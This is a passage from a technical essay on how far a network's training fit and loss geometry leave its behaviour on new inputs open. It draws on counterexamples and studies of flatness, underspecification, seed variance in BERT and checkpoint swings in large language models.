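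This measure differs from the dimension of the preimage. The squared-error loss for the output u² + v² is (u² + v²)², and the region where it is below ε is a disc of area π√ε. So λ is 1/2, the same as for the loss u², which has a line of solutions rather than a single point.

### Two solutions with identical surroundings

Even a complete description of the training loss around a solution can leave the output on a new input open. Consider a model with three parameters:

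f(x) = wx + a·ReLU(x − b)

The training inputs are 0 and 1, with targets 0 and 1. If w = 1 and b = 2, the ReLU unit outputs 0 on both training inputs, so the model fits them exactly for any value of a, including a = 0 and a = 100.

As long as b stays above 1, the unit outputs 0 on the training data. The model's outputs are then 0 and w, and the loss is (w − 1)², which doesn't depend on a or b. Adding 100 to a therefore maps the neighbourhood of one solution exactly onto that of the other, with the same loss at every corresponding point.

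| | a = 0 | a = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs on 0 and 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Training loss nearby | (w − 1)² | (w − 1)² |
| Curvature along w, a, b | 2, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0 |
| Local learning coefficient of the training loss | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Output on 3 | 3 | 103 |
| w² + a² | 1 | 10,001 |

The solutions at *a* = 0 and *a* = 100 have the same loss derivatives of every order and the same volume of low-loss parameters within any radius smaller than 1. They also lie in the same basin, because *a* can move from 0 to 100 without raising the loss. The model's output on the input 3 is 3 + *a*, so it can be any number within that basin.

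Even if the training set contained every point between 0 and 1, each with a target equal to the input, the loss near both solutions would still depend only on w. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes degenerate solutions as lying in broad basins where many parameter settings "implement a similar function". In this example, these settings compute the same function for inputs between 0 and 1, but their outputs can differ without limit for inputs beyond 2.

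A penalty on large weights gives the two solutions different losses. If the developers add 0.01(w² + a²) to the loss, the penalty is 0.01 at a = 0 and 100.01 at a = 100. Gradient descent from the second solution then shrinks a towards 0, while w settles at 1/1.01. The output on 3 approaches 2.97. Without the penalty, a would not change, because the training loss has no slope in that direction.

The penalty is separate from the training loss. Developers compute it from the weights alone, and they choose it because they prefer small weights. With a penalty of 0.01(a − 100)² instead, training would lead to an output near 103. If 103 were the correct answer, the usual penalty would have moved the model's output away from it. The two training examples give no reason to choose one penalty over the other.

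The new input does not have to be far away. With two hidden layers, a network can hide a spike between its training inputs:

f(x) = wx + a·ReLU(0.1 − ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(0.5 − x))

The outer unit receives −0.4 at both training points, x = 0 and x = 1, so it outputs 0 there, and still does if any of the weights inside it change slightly. At x = 0.5 it outputs 0.1. With w = 1, the network's output at that point is 0.5 if a is 0 and 10.5 if a is 100, but the training loss has the same shape around both solutions.

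The same spike can be visible to the training loss in a different architecture. One hidden layer can produce it as

a·[ReLU(x − 0.4) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(x − 0.6)]

At x = 1 all three units are active, and their contributions cancel: 0.6 − 1 + 0.4 = 0. If the position of the bend at 0.4 is trainable, moving it by a small amount t changes the output at x = 1 by −at. The curvature in that direction is 2a², which is 0 without the spike and 20,000 when a is 100. The spike therefore shows up in the sharpness here, although it did not when a network with two hidden layers computed the same function.

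Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, also found mixed results for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. In some settings, they proved that flatness implies generalisation. In others, some of the flattest possible solutions failed to generalise, and so did the solutions found by algorithms that minimise sharpness. In a third kind of setting, some of the flattest solutions failed to generalise, but the algorithms still found solutions that did. They concluded that the relationship between sharpness and generalisation depends on the data distribution and the architecture.

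### What "geometry alone" means

The counterexample shows that nobody can work out f(3) from geometry alone. Geometry here means the training loss at every small displacement from the solution, without the architecture or the parameter values. Someone who also knows the architecture and parameter values can compute f(3) = 1·3 + 100·(3 − 2) = 103.

Mapping the loss surface over larger distances gives more information about the parameters. If b drops from 2 to 0.9 when a is 100, the output on 1 jumps to 11 and the loss to 100, but when a is 0, neither changes. A measure of sharpness that covers a radius of more than 1 can therefore distinguish the two solutions. However, for any fixed radius, there is another pair of solutions that the measure cannot distinguish. With b = 1,000, the loss surfaces around the two solutions match out to a distance of 999, but for the input 1,001 one solution outputs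 1,001 and the other 1,101.

Even the entire loss landscape does not determine a network's outputs on new inputs unless the architecture is also known. Suppose the formula for f had an extra term x(x − 1), with no parameters of its own. That term is zero at both training inputs, so adding it would not change the loss at any parameter setting, but it would raise every output on 3 by 6. Levine concludes more generally that when networks reach equally low loss with different algorithms, predicting what they do on inputs unlike the training data requires knowing the algorithm as well as the loss.

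The shape also depends on which examples are in the training set. Suppose we add the input 3 with target 3. The solution with a = 100 now has a loss of 10,000. The solution with a = 0 still fits exactly, but it is sharper than before. The new example's gradient is (3, 1, 0), which raises the sum of the curvatures from 2 to 22, although the function is still f(x) = x. The formula H = 2GGᵀ implies that adding an example the network already fits can never reduce the curvature in any direction.

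*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) uses this dependence on the data to suggest why training on a small dataset does not find the better solutions that training on a larger one does. The solutions found with little data may generalise worse but still occupy the largest volume in the small dataset's loss landscape. If so, they are counterexamples to the idea that flatter solutions generalise better.

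### One function with many values of sharpness

Two parameter settings can also compute the same function even though the loss curves very differently around them. For example, suppose f(x) = a·ReLU(wx) is trained with squared error on the single input 1 with target 1. At w = 1 and a = 1, the largest curvature of the loss is 4. Dividing w by 100 and multiplying a by 100 leaves the output unchanged on every input, but raises the largest curvature to about 20,000.

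Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) proved in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that rescaling the layers of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network, without changing its outputs, can make the largest curvature at any minimum with a nonzero Hessian exceed any chosen number. So if one solution generalises better than another, the better one can always be rescaled to be sharper than the worse one. In deeper networks, rescaling can raise many curvatures at once. If the Hessian has rank r and the smallest layer has n weights, at least r − n of the Hessian's curvatures can exceed any chosen number.

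Other definitions of flatness have related problems. One uses the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays close to its minimum value. Dinh and colleagues showed that this volume is infinite for every minimum of such a network where neither layer is all zeros, so all these minima are equally flat by this definition. Another definition uses the highest loss within a fixed distance ε of the solution. Rescaling can shrink the first layer until its total size is ε. Setting that layer to zero is then a change of size ε, and it makes the network return the same output for every input. The highest loss within ε is therefore at least that of the best constant function. Dinh and colleagues could not find a similar failure for a version that measures the loss only along randomly chosen directions.

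More basically, the choice of parameters is itself arbitrary. If a program stores η = w/10 instead of w, the loss (w − 1)² becomes (10η − 1)² and its curvature rises from 2 to 200. A change of coordinates that stretches some regions more than others can flatten one minimum and leave the others unchanged. Dinh and colleagues therefore concluded that comparisons of flatness are meaningless without a specified parametrisation.

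Flatness may still correlate with test accuracy among the networks that training actually produces. Dinh and colleagues acknowledged that other researchers had observed this correlation, and training may seldom reach the extreme rescalings in their proofs. Some measures are also unaffected by rescaling. *Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that rescaling leaves the rank of the training gradients unchanged, so the objection does not apply to Hebbar's rank. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) proves the same for the local learning coefficient, and confirms in a simple test that its estimates of the coefficient can also stay unchanged. But the two solutions with the silent unit have the same rank and the same local learning coefficient, even though their outputs on the input 3 differ by 100.

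## How differently do real networks with the same fit behave on new inputs?

The counterexamples so far use only a few units, so they do not show whether networks of practical size can differ as much. Experiments show that they can, but how much they differ depends on how researchers find the networks and which properties they hold equal.

Few experiments check whether two networks share a preimage. Some experiments match networks on training accuracy, which is a weaker condition because the networks' scores can still differ. Others match them on training loss, or on accuracy on held-out examples from the same source. Equal held-out accuracy doesn't imply equal training outputs, but it excludes networks that have only memorised the training set.

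### Solutions built to fail

One way to find a bad solution is to train for it. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, used a loss with two parts. The first part falls when the network classifies the training set correctly. The second falls when it misclassifies a "poison set" of other labelled examples from the same source. If p(x, y) is the probability that the network gives to the correct label y, the loss is

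(1 − β) × (average of −log p(x, y) over the training set) + β × (average of −log(1 − p(x, y)) over the poison set)

where β is the share of poisoned examples in each batch. A large enough network can bring both parts close to zero.

Their first task was to separate two classes of points arranged in a spiral. Ordinary SGD reached perfect training accuracy and 98.5% test accuracy. Huang and colleagues then started the poisoned training from the parameters SGD had reached at every tenth pass over the data. They found nearby solutions with near-perfect training accuracy but test accuracy below 53%, where guessing gets 50%.

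They repeated the comparison on photographs of house numbers with ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. Both networks started from the same weights and reached 100% training accuracy. The ordinary one got 97.1% of the test images right and the poisoned one 28.2%.

The networks in these experiments had equal training accuracy, but Huang and colleagues did not show that their outputs on the training data were identical. The poisoned networks also learned from labelled examples that ordinary training never uses. The results therefore show that bad solutions exist, even close to the path of ordinary training, but not that ordinary training would ever end at one.

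In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) reached bad solutions without any extra labelled data. They made several copies of each training image, blacked out random pixels in each copy and gave every copy a random label. They trained a network until it had memorised these labels, then continued training it on the original images with the correct labels.

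The table gives the test accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Training accuracy was above 99.99% in every case. Data augmentation here means random crops and flips of the training images, and momentum means each step partly continues in the direction of earlier steps.

| Training on the correct labels | From a random start | After memorising random labels |
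|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With a penalty on large weights | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With all three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

With plain SGD, the starting point made a difference of almost 29 percentage points. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, the gap reached 40 points for some networks.

Of the three additions, data augmentation adds images to the training set, and so adds constraints, while the weight penalty changes the loss. Momentum changes neither the data nor the loss, yet on its own it closed nearly the whole gap. In that case, the difference between 56% and 89% came entirely from how the optimiser moved through the same loss landscape.

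Liu and colleagues also measured how far the weights moved, as a multiple of the length of the final weight vector. Plain SGD moved them 0.95 times that length from a random start but only 0.21 times from the memorising network, so in the second case it stopped at a fit close to where it began. With all three additions, SGD moved the weights 12.4 times the final length from the memorising network. The starting weights must therefore have been more than 11 times as long as the final ones, so most of the movement was shrinkage.

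*Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) started from the same kind of solution, with zero training loss and 48% test accuracy. Plain SGD would stay there, because the gradient is zero on every batch. Adding random noise to the labels keeps the gradients from vanishing, and with it SGD left the bad solution and came within one percentage point of an ordinary run's test accuracy. Label noise also helped when the starting solution had not been made bad on purpose. Gradient descent on the full training set, from a random start, fitted the data perfectly with 76% test accuracy, and SGD with label noise raised this to the level of an ordinary SGD run.

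### Looking for different solutions on purpose

Researchers can also search for networks that all do well on the available data but rely on different features of it. Suppose every bird in the training photographs appears against natural scenery and every car appears on a city street. A classifier could use either the object's shape or the background. Let s be 1 for a bird's shape and 0 for a car's, and let b be 1 for a natural background and 0 for a street. On the training data s and b are always equal, so the classifiers f₁ = s and f₂ = b give identical outputs. For a bird in a street, s is 1 and b is 0, so the classifiers disagree.

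Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, turned this idea into a training method. They trained several networks of the same architecture on the same data, with a penalty for relying on the same features. The penalty is the squared cosine of the angle between two networks' input gradients, which are the derivatives of the output with respect to the inputs rather than the parameters. In the example, the input gradient with respect to (s, b) is (1, 0) for f₁ and (0, 1) for f₂. These vectors are perpendicular, so the penalty is zero.

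With this penalty alone, two networks could still agree on every natural image. Their input gradients could be perpendicular only because the networks respond differently to patterns of isolated pixels that never occur in photographs. Teney and colleagues therefore added a second penalty that keeps the input gradients close to the directions in which natural images vary. They learned those directions from unlabelled images.

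Teney and colleagues trained three networks to answer questions about pictures. The networks gave identical answers on most of the training and validation data but relied on different parts of the picture. They did not agree on all of the data, so they do not share a preimage, and their training used a special loss that pushes them apart. But unlike the poisoned networks, they did not need wrong labels, and each used features that do predict the answer. Teney and colleagues conclude that developers cannot use accuracy on data from the original source to determine which network will do best elsewhere unless they make further assumptions.

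Ordinary training also produces networks that rely on one feature when either of two would suffice. In *A Neural Anisotropic View of Underspecification in Deep Learning*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Modas and colleagues (2021) divided the CIFAR-10 categories into two classes and added an extra channel to each photograph. The channel contained noise plus a faint fixed pattern whose sign indicated the class, so a network could solve the task from either the photograph or the pattern. After training, the researchers blanked out each source in turn to see which the network had used.

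All the networks reached a training loss close to zero on the same images and labels, but their architecture affected which information they used on new inputs. A fully connected network always used the pattern. Two convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, used either the pattern or the photograph but not both, depending on which pattern the researchers had chosen. For some patterns, they used only the photograph, although this gave worse test accuracy than the pattern would have.

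### Weights that the training images never use

Some differences between networks don't show up on training examples or held-out examples. In a set of handwritten digits, for instance, the corner pixels may be black (value 0) in every image. A first-layer weight attached to such a pixel is always multiplied by 0, so changing it doesn't affect any training output, and gradient descent leaves it at its random starting value. Izmailov and colleagues described this case in 2021.

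These weights are as free as θ₃ was in the linear model, so networks that differ only in them share a preimage. If the source never produces an image with a lit corner, these networks also give identical outputs on every in-distribution input, so testing on such inputs cannot distinguish them.

Now suppose a new scanner turns 60 dead pixels white, giving them the value 1. If the weights from these pixels to a hidden unit started as independent random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.05, the unit's input changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.05 × √60, or about 0.39. The change is different for every unit and every training run. A penalty on large weights prevents this by shrinking the unused weights towards zero, as it did with the silent unit.

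### Training runs that differ only by chance

Developers normally train a network from one random seed, a number that determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. If several seeds give the same held-out accuracy, developers usually treat the resulting networks as interchangeable. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if, even with the same architecture and training data, it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data.

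They began with a standard model of an epidemic, in which the number of infected people, I, changes at the rate

dI/dt = (β·S/N − 1/D)·I

Here N is the size of the population, S is the number of people who can still catch the disease, β is the transmission rate and D is how long an infected person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic S is almost equal to N, so infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. Early data can therefore determine this difference but not β or D separately. For example, β = 0.5 with D = 4 days and β = 0.3 with D = 20 days both give a growth rate of 0.25 per day. But by the standard formula for this model, 15% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and 53% in the second.

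D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to simulated early data by gradient descent. Parameter settings that fitted the data identically predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart, and the starting value of D determined the prediction.

They also analysed a network with one hidden layer, in the limit of many units and many examples. The first layer's weights are random, and training adjusts only the output weights. With more units than training examples, two such networks can both fit the training data exactly and have the same average error on new data from the same source. But for each network, some small shift of all the inputs roughly triples its error and hardly affects the other's.

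For large image classifiers, they could only compare training runs. They trained a ResNet-50 network 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the seed. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on another image collection, and trained it further on ImageNet in 30 separate runs. They tested all 80 networks on artificially corrupted copies of the ImageNet test images and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

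| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, held out | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

On pixelated images, the accuracy of the ResNet-50 runs varied more than 20 times as much as on the original test images. A run's accuracy on the original images was also a poor predictor of its accuracy on the corrupted ones. But the seed explains only a small part of the drop in accuracy. Pixelation sharply lowered the accuracy of every run, by 56 percentage points on average, while the typical difference between runs was 2 or 3 points.

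Networks with similar average accuracy can still classify many individual images differently. Two ResNet-50 networks chose different categories for 16% of the ImageNet test images, although their accuracies were nearly identical. On ObjectNet they disagreed 51% of the time, compared with 25% on ImageNet images from the same categories. Accuracy on ObjectNet was only 26%, so many of these disagreements were probably between two wrong answers.

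D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from another common reason for failure, in which every network with the best possible accuracy fails in the same way. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions that they suspect are cancerous. If the training images include the marks, the marks help predict cancer, so every network with the best possible accuracy will use them and then fail on unmarked skin. When a procedure is underspecified, some networks with the best accuracy would work in the new setting, but neither the training nor the usual testing identifies them.

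D'Amour and colleagues also found signs of underspecification in medical systems. They tested ten networks for detecting eye disease that differed only in the starting weights of their last stage of training. The networks' results varied more on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the usual test set. Two of the networks gave almost equally reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but the reliability of their probabilities clearly differed for the new type. Some extra variation was expected because the new set had only 287 photographs, compared with 3,712 in the usual test set, but a statistical test that allowed for this still gave a p-value of 0.007. The evidence from a system for diagnosing skin conditions was weaker. Its accuracy on one skin type varied more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03), but D'Amour and colleagues describe that analysis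 as exploratory.

### A hundred copies of BERT

The seed can matter much more for language. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained Google's language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset where the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Every run started from the same released BERT weights, and the runs differed only in the starting weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the examples.

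All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out MNLI examples. On average, pairs of models agreed on 93.1% of the examples. All 100 models were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples and wrong on 526.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer that the first sentence implies the second whenever it contains all of the second sentence's words. This fails for "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%.

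This difference is far too large to come from the choice of test sentences. Even with only 100 test sentences, sampling error would have a standard deviation of at most 5 percentage points. The models also performed fairly consistently in five of the six main categories of HANS, so general instability doesn't explain the difference either. The variation was concentrated in examples where the correct answer was "does not imply" and the word-overlap shortcut gave the wrong one. Even the best models were only moderately better than guessing on these examples, so it would be wrong to divide the 100 models into some that had learned grammar and others that hadn't.

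McCoy and colleagues compared the models' held-out accuracy, not their training outputs. They suggest that the loss surface has many local minima that are equally attractive to a learner with weak inductive biases. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites later evidence that the more successful and less successful models lie in separate basins.

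Earlier experiments on artificial tasks had found similar variation. McCoy and colleagues describe one by Weber and colleagues (2018), in which 50 networks learned to replace symbols. All 50 were more than 99% accurate on held-out examples from the same source as the training data, but their accuracy on the most variable of the other tests ranged from nearly 0% to over 90%. The BERT result showed that such variation can also occur when the training set is natural language and nobody designed it to be ambiguous.

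D'Amour and colleagues found something similar with BERT. They repeated its original training from five random seeds, then trained each of the five copies on a specific task 20 separate times. In one task, the models rated how similar two sentences were. All matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90, but some relied much more than others on gender stereotypes about jobs. The researchers measured how much closer a model rated "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" than to "a man is walking", and did the same for other jobs. The correlation between these differences and the real share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models.

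Differences between runs can be smaller over the whole original source than they appear on a test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports on two sizes of BERT, each trained 1,000 times on a small set of sentence pairs. For the smaller model, the error rate on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but the estimated standard deviation over the whole source was only 0.21 points. Most of the variation on the test set arose because its particular examples suited some runs better than others. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so most of the variation remained over the whole source. Runs therefore often, but not always, perform equally well on average on the original source.

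### One language model at different points in its training

These experiments date from 2018 to 2023, and the larger BERT has 340 million parameters. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied much larger language models, but compared checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) from the same run instead of models trained from different seeds. It used OLMo3, with 7 or 32 billion parameters, and Apertus, with 8 or 70 billion. The developers of both have released their training data and many checkpoints.

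Wen and colleagues designed tests in which a superficial pattern and the actual task lead to different answers. In one test, the prompt contains 32 solved sums whose answers are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 32, followed by an unsolved sum that breaks the sequence, such as 68 − 62. A model that continues the pattern answers 33, and a model that does the arithmetic answers 6.

The 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 got 81% of these right after training on 2.17 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Other tests showed similar swings. One prompt listed about 90 unremarkable facts about Adolf Hitler without naming him. From 2 trillion tokens onwards, the model identified him about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on further questions, such as what his doctor's name was, moved between 20% and 95% from one checkpoint to the next.

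The researchers checked several ordinary explanations:

- The models might have been unstable on everything. But on ten common datasets, including sentiment classification and word problems, accuracy stayed stable throughout training.
- A small change in probabilities might have tipped many answers at once. But the difference between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers also swung widely.
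- The models might have known the answer and failed to express it in the right format. In all the prompt tests except the one about historical figures, the researchers compared the probabilities of fixed answers, which avoids this problem.
- Each training step might have been knocking the model back and forth. But one further step changed the test probabilities only negligibly, even with a high learning rate.
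- Averaging the weights of several checkpoints might have smoothed out the swings. Averaging five of them helped but did not remove the problem.

The single-step check is limited because behaviour that hardly changes in one step can still change gradually over thousands. Neighbouring checkpoints in the arithmetic example are 20 billion tokens apart, which is many steps.

Wen and colleagues suggest that general and superficial ways of solving a problem compete for limited capacity within the model, and that the data in each stretch of training can determine which prevails. They have some evidence for the role of the data from what they call a preliminary experiment, which involved only one test. When they continued training from one checkpoint, the model settled into continuing the sequence if the text was selected to favour pattern-matching, and into doing the sums if it was selected to favour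 the arithmetic.

The differences between checkpoints also affected what the models learned later. Wen and colleagues further trained several checkpoints on code with security flaws, which can make a language model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Some checkpoints became more likely to choose such answers, and others became slightly less likely. They also gave the same further training in mathematics to two checkpoints, one from 4.5 trillion tokens into training that had done well on their tests and one from 4.9 trillion that had done badly. The earlier checkpoint then scored 36.3% on a set of difficult science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%.

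These checkpoints need not belong to the same preimage. They have seen different amounts of text, and a smooth loss curve shows only that their average loss is similar, so their outputs on the training text could differ in many places. The results show that behaviour on unusual prompts can change completely while average loss and ordinary test scores remain steady. This is weaker than showing that such a change can happen when the training outputs are identical.

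Continuing the sequence also may not be a mistake. The models are trained to predict text, and 33 is a reasonable prediction after 32 answers in numerical order. The training data may contain too little evidence to settle which continuation is right. If so, the test is a good example of an output that the fit doesn't determine, but a less convincing example of a model losing an ability.

Wen and colleagues tested whether measures of complexity could identify the checkpoints that generalised well. Several of the measures are calculated from numbers λ₁, λ₂, … that describe how widely the model's activations or gradients spread in different directions. The participation ratio, for example, is (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ². It equals 3 if three of the numbers are equal and the rest are zero, and 1 if only one is nonzero. Another measure is the largest number divided by the sum of them all, which the researchers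 use as an indicator of sharpness.

For each measure, they picked the network layer where it correlated most strongly with test performance. Averaged over 14 datasets, the strengths of these correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.56, but random numbers reached 0.4 by the same procedure, because with many layers to choose from, some will correlate well by chance. The same measure could also correlate strongly and positively with performance in one layer and strongly and negatively in another. Even within a single layer, some checkpoints that generalised well had a high value and others a low one.

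In the May 2026 blog version, Wen and colleagues claimed that this refuted the belief that simpler solutions generalise better. In the September paper, they moved the analysis to an appendix and made the more cautious claim that a single measure of complexity cannot capture generalisation. This fits the evidence better, since some measures had correlations of 0.7 to 0.9 on individual datasets. They also computed these measures on the test prompts, not the training data, so the experiment did not directly test whether the shape of the training loss predicts generalisation.

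## If the fit leaves so much open, why do trained networks usually generalise?

Huang and colleagues got their worst networks by training them to make mistakes, and Liu and colleagues got theirs by starting from a network that had memorised random labels. Ordinary training starts from random weights and rarely ends at such a solution, although the training loss doesn't rule it out. Something besides the fit must therefore make the better solutions more likely. The candidates are the starting weights, penalties on large weights, the architecture, the path gradient descent takes, and the possibility that good solutions outnumber bad ones.

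### Starting weights and weight decay

The linear model θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + θ₃x₃, which fits the training data exactly at (1, 2, t) for any t, shows the simplest kind of selection. The derivative of the loss with respect to θ₃ is a sum of errors, each multiplied by x₃. Since x₃ is 0 in both training inputs, gradient descent never changes θ₃. If θ₃ starts at 0.8, training ends at (1, 2, 0.8), and the output on (0, 0, 1) is 0.8.

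In any linear model, the gradient of the squared error is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so gradient descent changes the parameters only along directions in the span of those inputs. The part of the starting parameters perpendicular to that span doesn't change. If the parameters start at zero, gradient descent reaches the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, here (1, 2, 0), even though the loss has no term that penalises large weights. Researchers call this kind of preference an implicit bias.

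Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which in plain gradient descent is the same as adding a penalty on squared weights to the loss. If each step multiplies θ₃ by 0.999, θ₃ falls from 0.8 to about 0.005 in 5,000 steps.

In the image classifiers that Liu and colleagues trained, starting from weights that had memorised random labels lowered test accuracy, and a penalty on large weights (weight decay) recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. From a random start, it added less than three percentage points. Weight decay can therefore correct for a bad start, but ordinary training mostly succeeds without it. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) argues more generally that networks seem to generalise well even without explicit penalties, so the penalties can't be the main explanation. This doesn't explain why random starting weights are usually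 good ones.

### A formula for networks whose gradients stay constant

If a network's parameters move very little during training, its behavioural gradients stay close to their starting values, and the network acts like a linear model in the parameter changes. One can then write down its output on a new input x* exactly. Let f₀ be the network before training, X the training inputs and y their targets, and let K(x, x′) be the dot product of the behavioural gradients on x and x′. If gradient descent on the squared error reaches an exact fit, then

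f(x*) = f₀(x*) + K(x*, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X))

Gradient descent can only change the parameters by a weighted sum of training gradients, Gc, where G has those gradients as its columns. To fit the data, the change must correct every training error, so GᵀGc = y − f₀(X). The matrix GᵀG is K(X, X), which is invertible if the training gradients are linearly independent. Solving for c and multiplying by K(x*, X) gives the change in the output on x*.

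Each source of selection has its own place in the formula:

- The data supply X and y.
- The starting weights supply f₀. If the gradient on x* is perpendicular to every training gradient, K(x*, X) is zero and the output stays at f₀(x*). This is what happened to the input (0, 0, 1) above.
- The architecture, together with the starting weights, supplies K, which fixes how far a correction at one input carries over to another.

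K depends on more than which functions a network can compute. For example, the model f(x) = θ₁x + cθ₂x², where c is a fixed constant, can compute the same functions for every nonzero c. If both parameters start at zero and the model is trained on the single input 1 with target 1, the formula gives f(x) = (x + c²x²)/(1 + c²), so the function that training finds depends on c.

| c | Output on 1 (training) | Output on 1.05 | Output on 3 |
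|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.05 | 3.06 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.08 | 6.00 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.10 | 8.94 |

A larger c lets a small θ₂ produce a large curve, so the fit with the smallest weights bends more. The three models give nearly the same outputs close to the training input, but their outputs differ at an input of 3.

The formula is only approximate for real networks. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (Maddox, Benton and Wilson, 2020) cites earlier work showing that K is constant in the limit of infinitely wide networks but changes during training at any finite width.

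Architecture also matters a great deal. In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) trained six architectures on CIFAR-10 with many optimisers, penalties and starting weights. For fully connected networks, the median error was 1.5% on the training images and 39.7% on the test images. For a large convolutional ResNet, the medians were 0.0% and 9.6%. Size does not explain the difference, because a ResNet with 0.3 million parameters had a test error of 17.6%, less than half that of the fully connected network with 3.8 million.

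### The volume hypothesis

The commenter who compared a preimage to a cylinder concluded that trained networks must be very unusual points in it. The volume hypothesis is the opposite claim that, among the parameter settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill far more of parameter space than those that don't. If so, almost any method of finding a fit would produce a network that generalises well, and gradient descent would need no special properties to do so. Since literal volumes can be infinite, researchers usually measure the volume of a group of settings as the probability of drawing one of them from a fixed distribution, such as the one used to choose the starting weights.

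Suppose someone draws networks at random until one fits n training examples, and let p be the probability that a single draw computes the right function. A network that errs on more than 5% of inputs from the source fits n independent examples with probability below 0.95ⁿ. So the probability that the first fit is this bad is at most 0.95ⁿ/p. If p is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, 4,600 examples bring this below 1%. If p is 10⁻²⁰⁰, about 9,100 are enough. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, so the right function can be extremely rare among all networks while most of those that fit still err on no more than 5% of inputs.

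The remaining step is to show that p is not too small. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) does this for ReLU networks by placing a small network inside a large one. Suppose a network of width w and depth d explains the data, and the full architecture has width W and depth D. Strongly negative biases keep the outputs of the extra units at zero. Most of the weights leaving those units can then take any value, because they multiply zeros, while the weights copied from the small network only need to stay close to their original values. A large volume of parameter settings therefore computes nearly the same function.

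Ignoring constants and logarithms, Madhow and Wang's bound on the error is wdWD/n, where w and d are the width and depth of the smallest network that explains the data, W and D are those of the larger network containing it, and n is the number of training examples. For a network of width 10 and depth 3 inside one of width 1,000 and depth 10, wdWD is 300,000, while the larger network has about nine million parameters. The number of examples needed therefore depends partly on the size of the smaller network. Madhow and Wang also prove a weaker bound for training sets with some wrong labels. As they acknowledge, nobody trains networks by drawing them uniformly from all those that fit, so the bound shows what the architecture could achieve by itself, not how real training works.

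Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, object to treating volume as the basic explanation, because whether a function generalises depends on the true function, which is not a property of parameter space. In their view, the more basic fact is that random weights produce simple functions much more often than complicated ones. Functions that generalise therefore occupy a large volume of parameter space when the true function is simple, but the same bias would favour wrong functions if the true one were complicated.

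### Drawing networks at random

The direct test is to draw random weights until a network classifies every training example correctly. *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang et al., 2023) did this with small training sets and found test accuracy comparable to that of SGD. According to the conference slides (2023), each weight came from between −1 and 1, and the training loss also had to fall below a threshold. Mingard and colleagues had argued in 2021 that SGD finds a given function roughly as often as random sampling would, although Pakman and colleagues point out that the argument relies on strong assumptions such as infinite width.

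Later results conflicted. In 2024, Peleg and Hein argued that Chiang and colleagues got their result because of how they initialised the networks and normalised the loss. In Peleg and Hein's own experiments, with two categories and at most 32 training examples, guessing generalised worse than SGD. In 2026, Yang and colleagues used larger training sets and estimated volumes with methods from molecular physics. They found that, in many cases, the largest share of low-loss networks generalised at least as well as networks trained with carefully tuned SGD.

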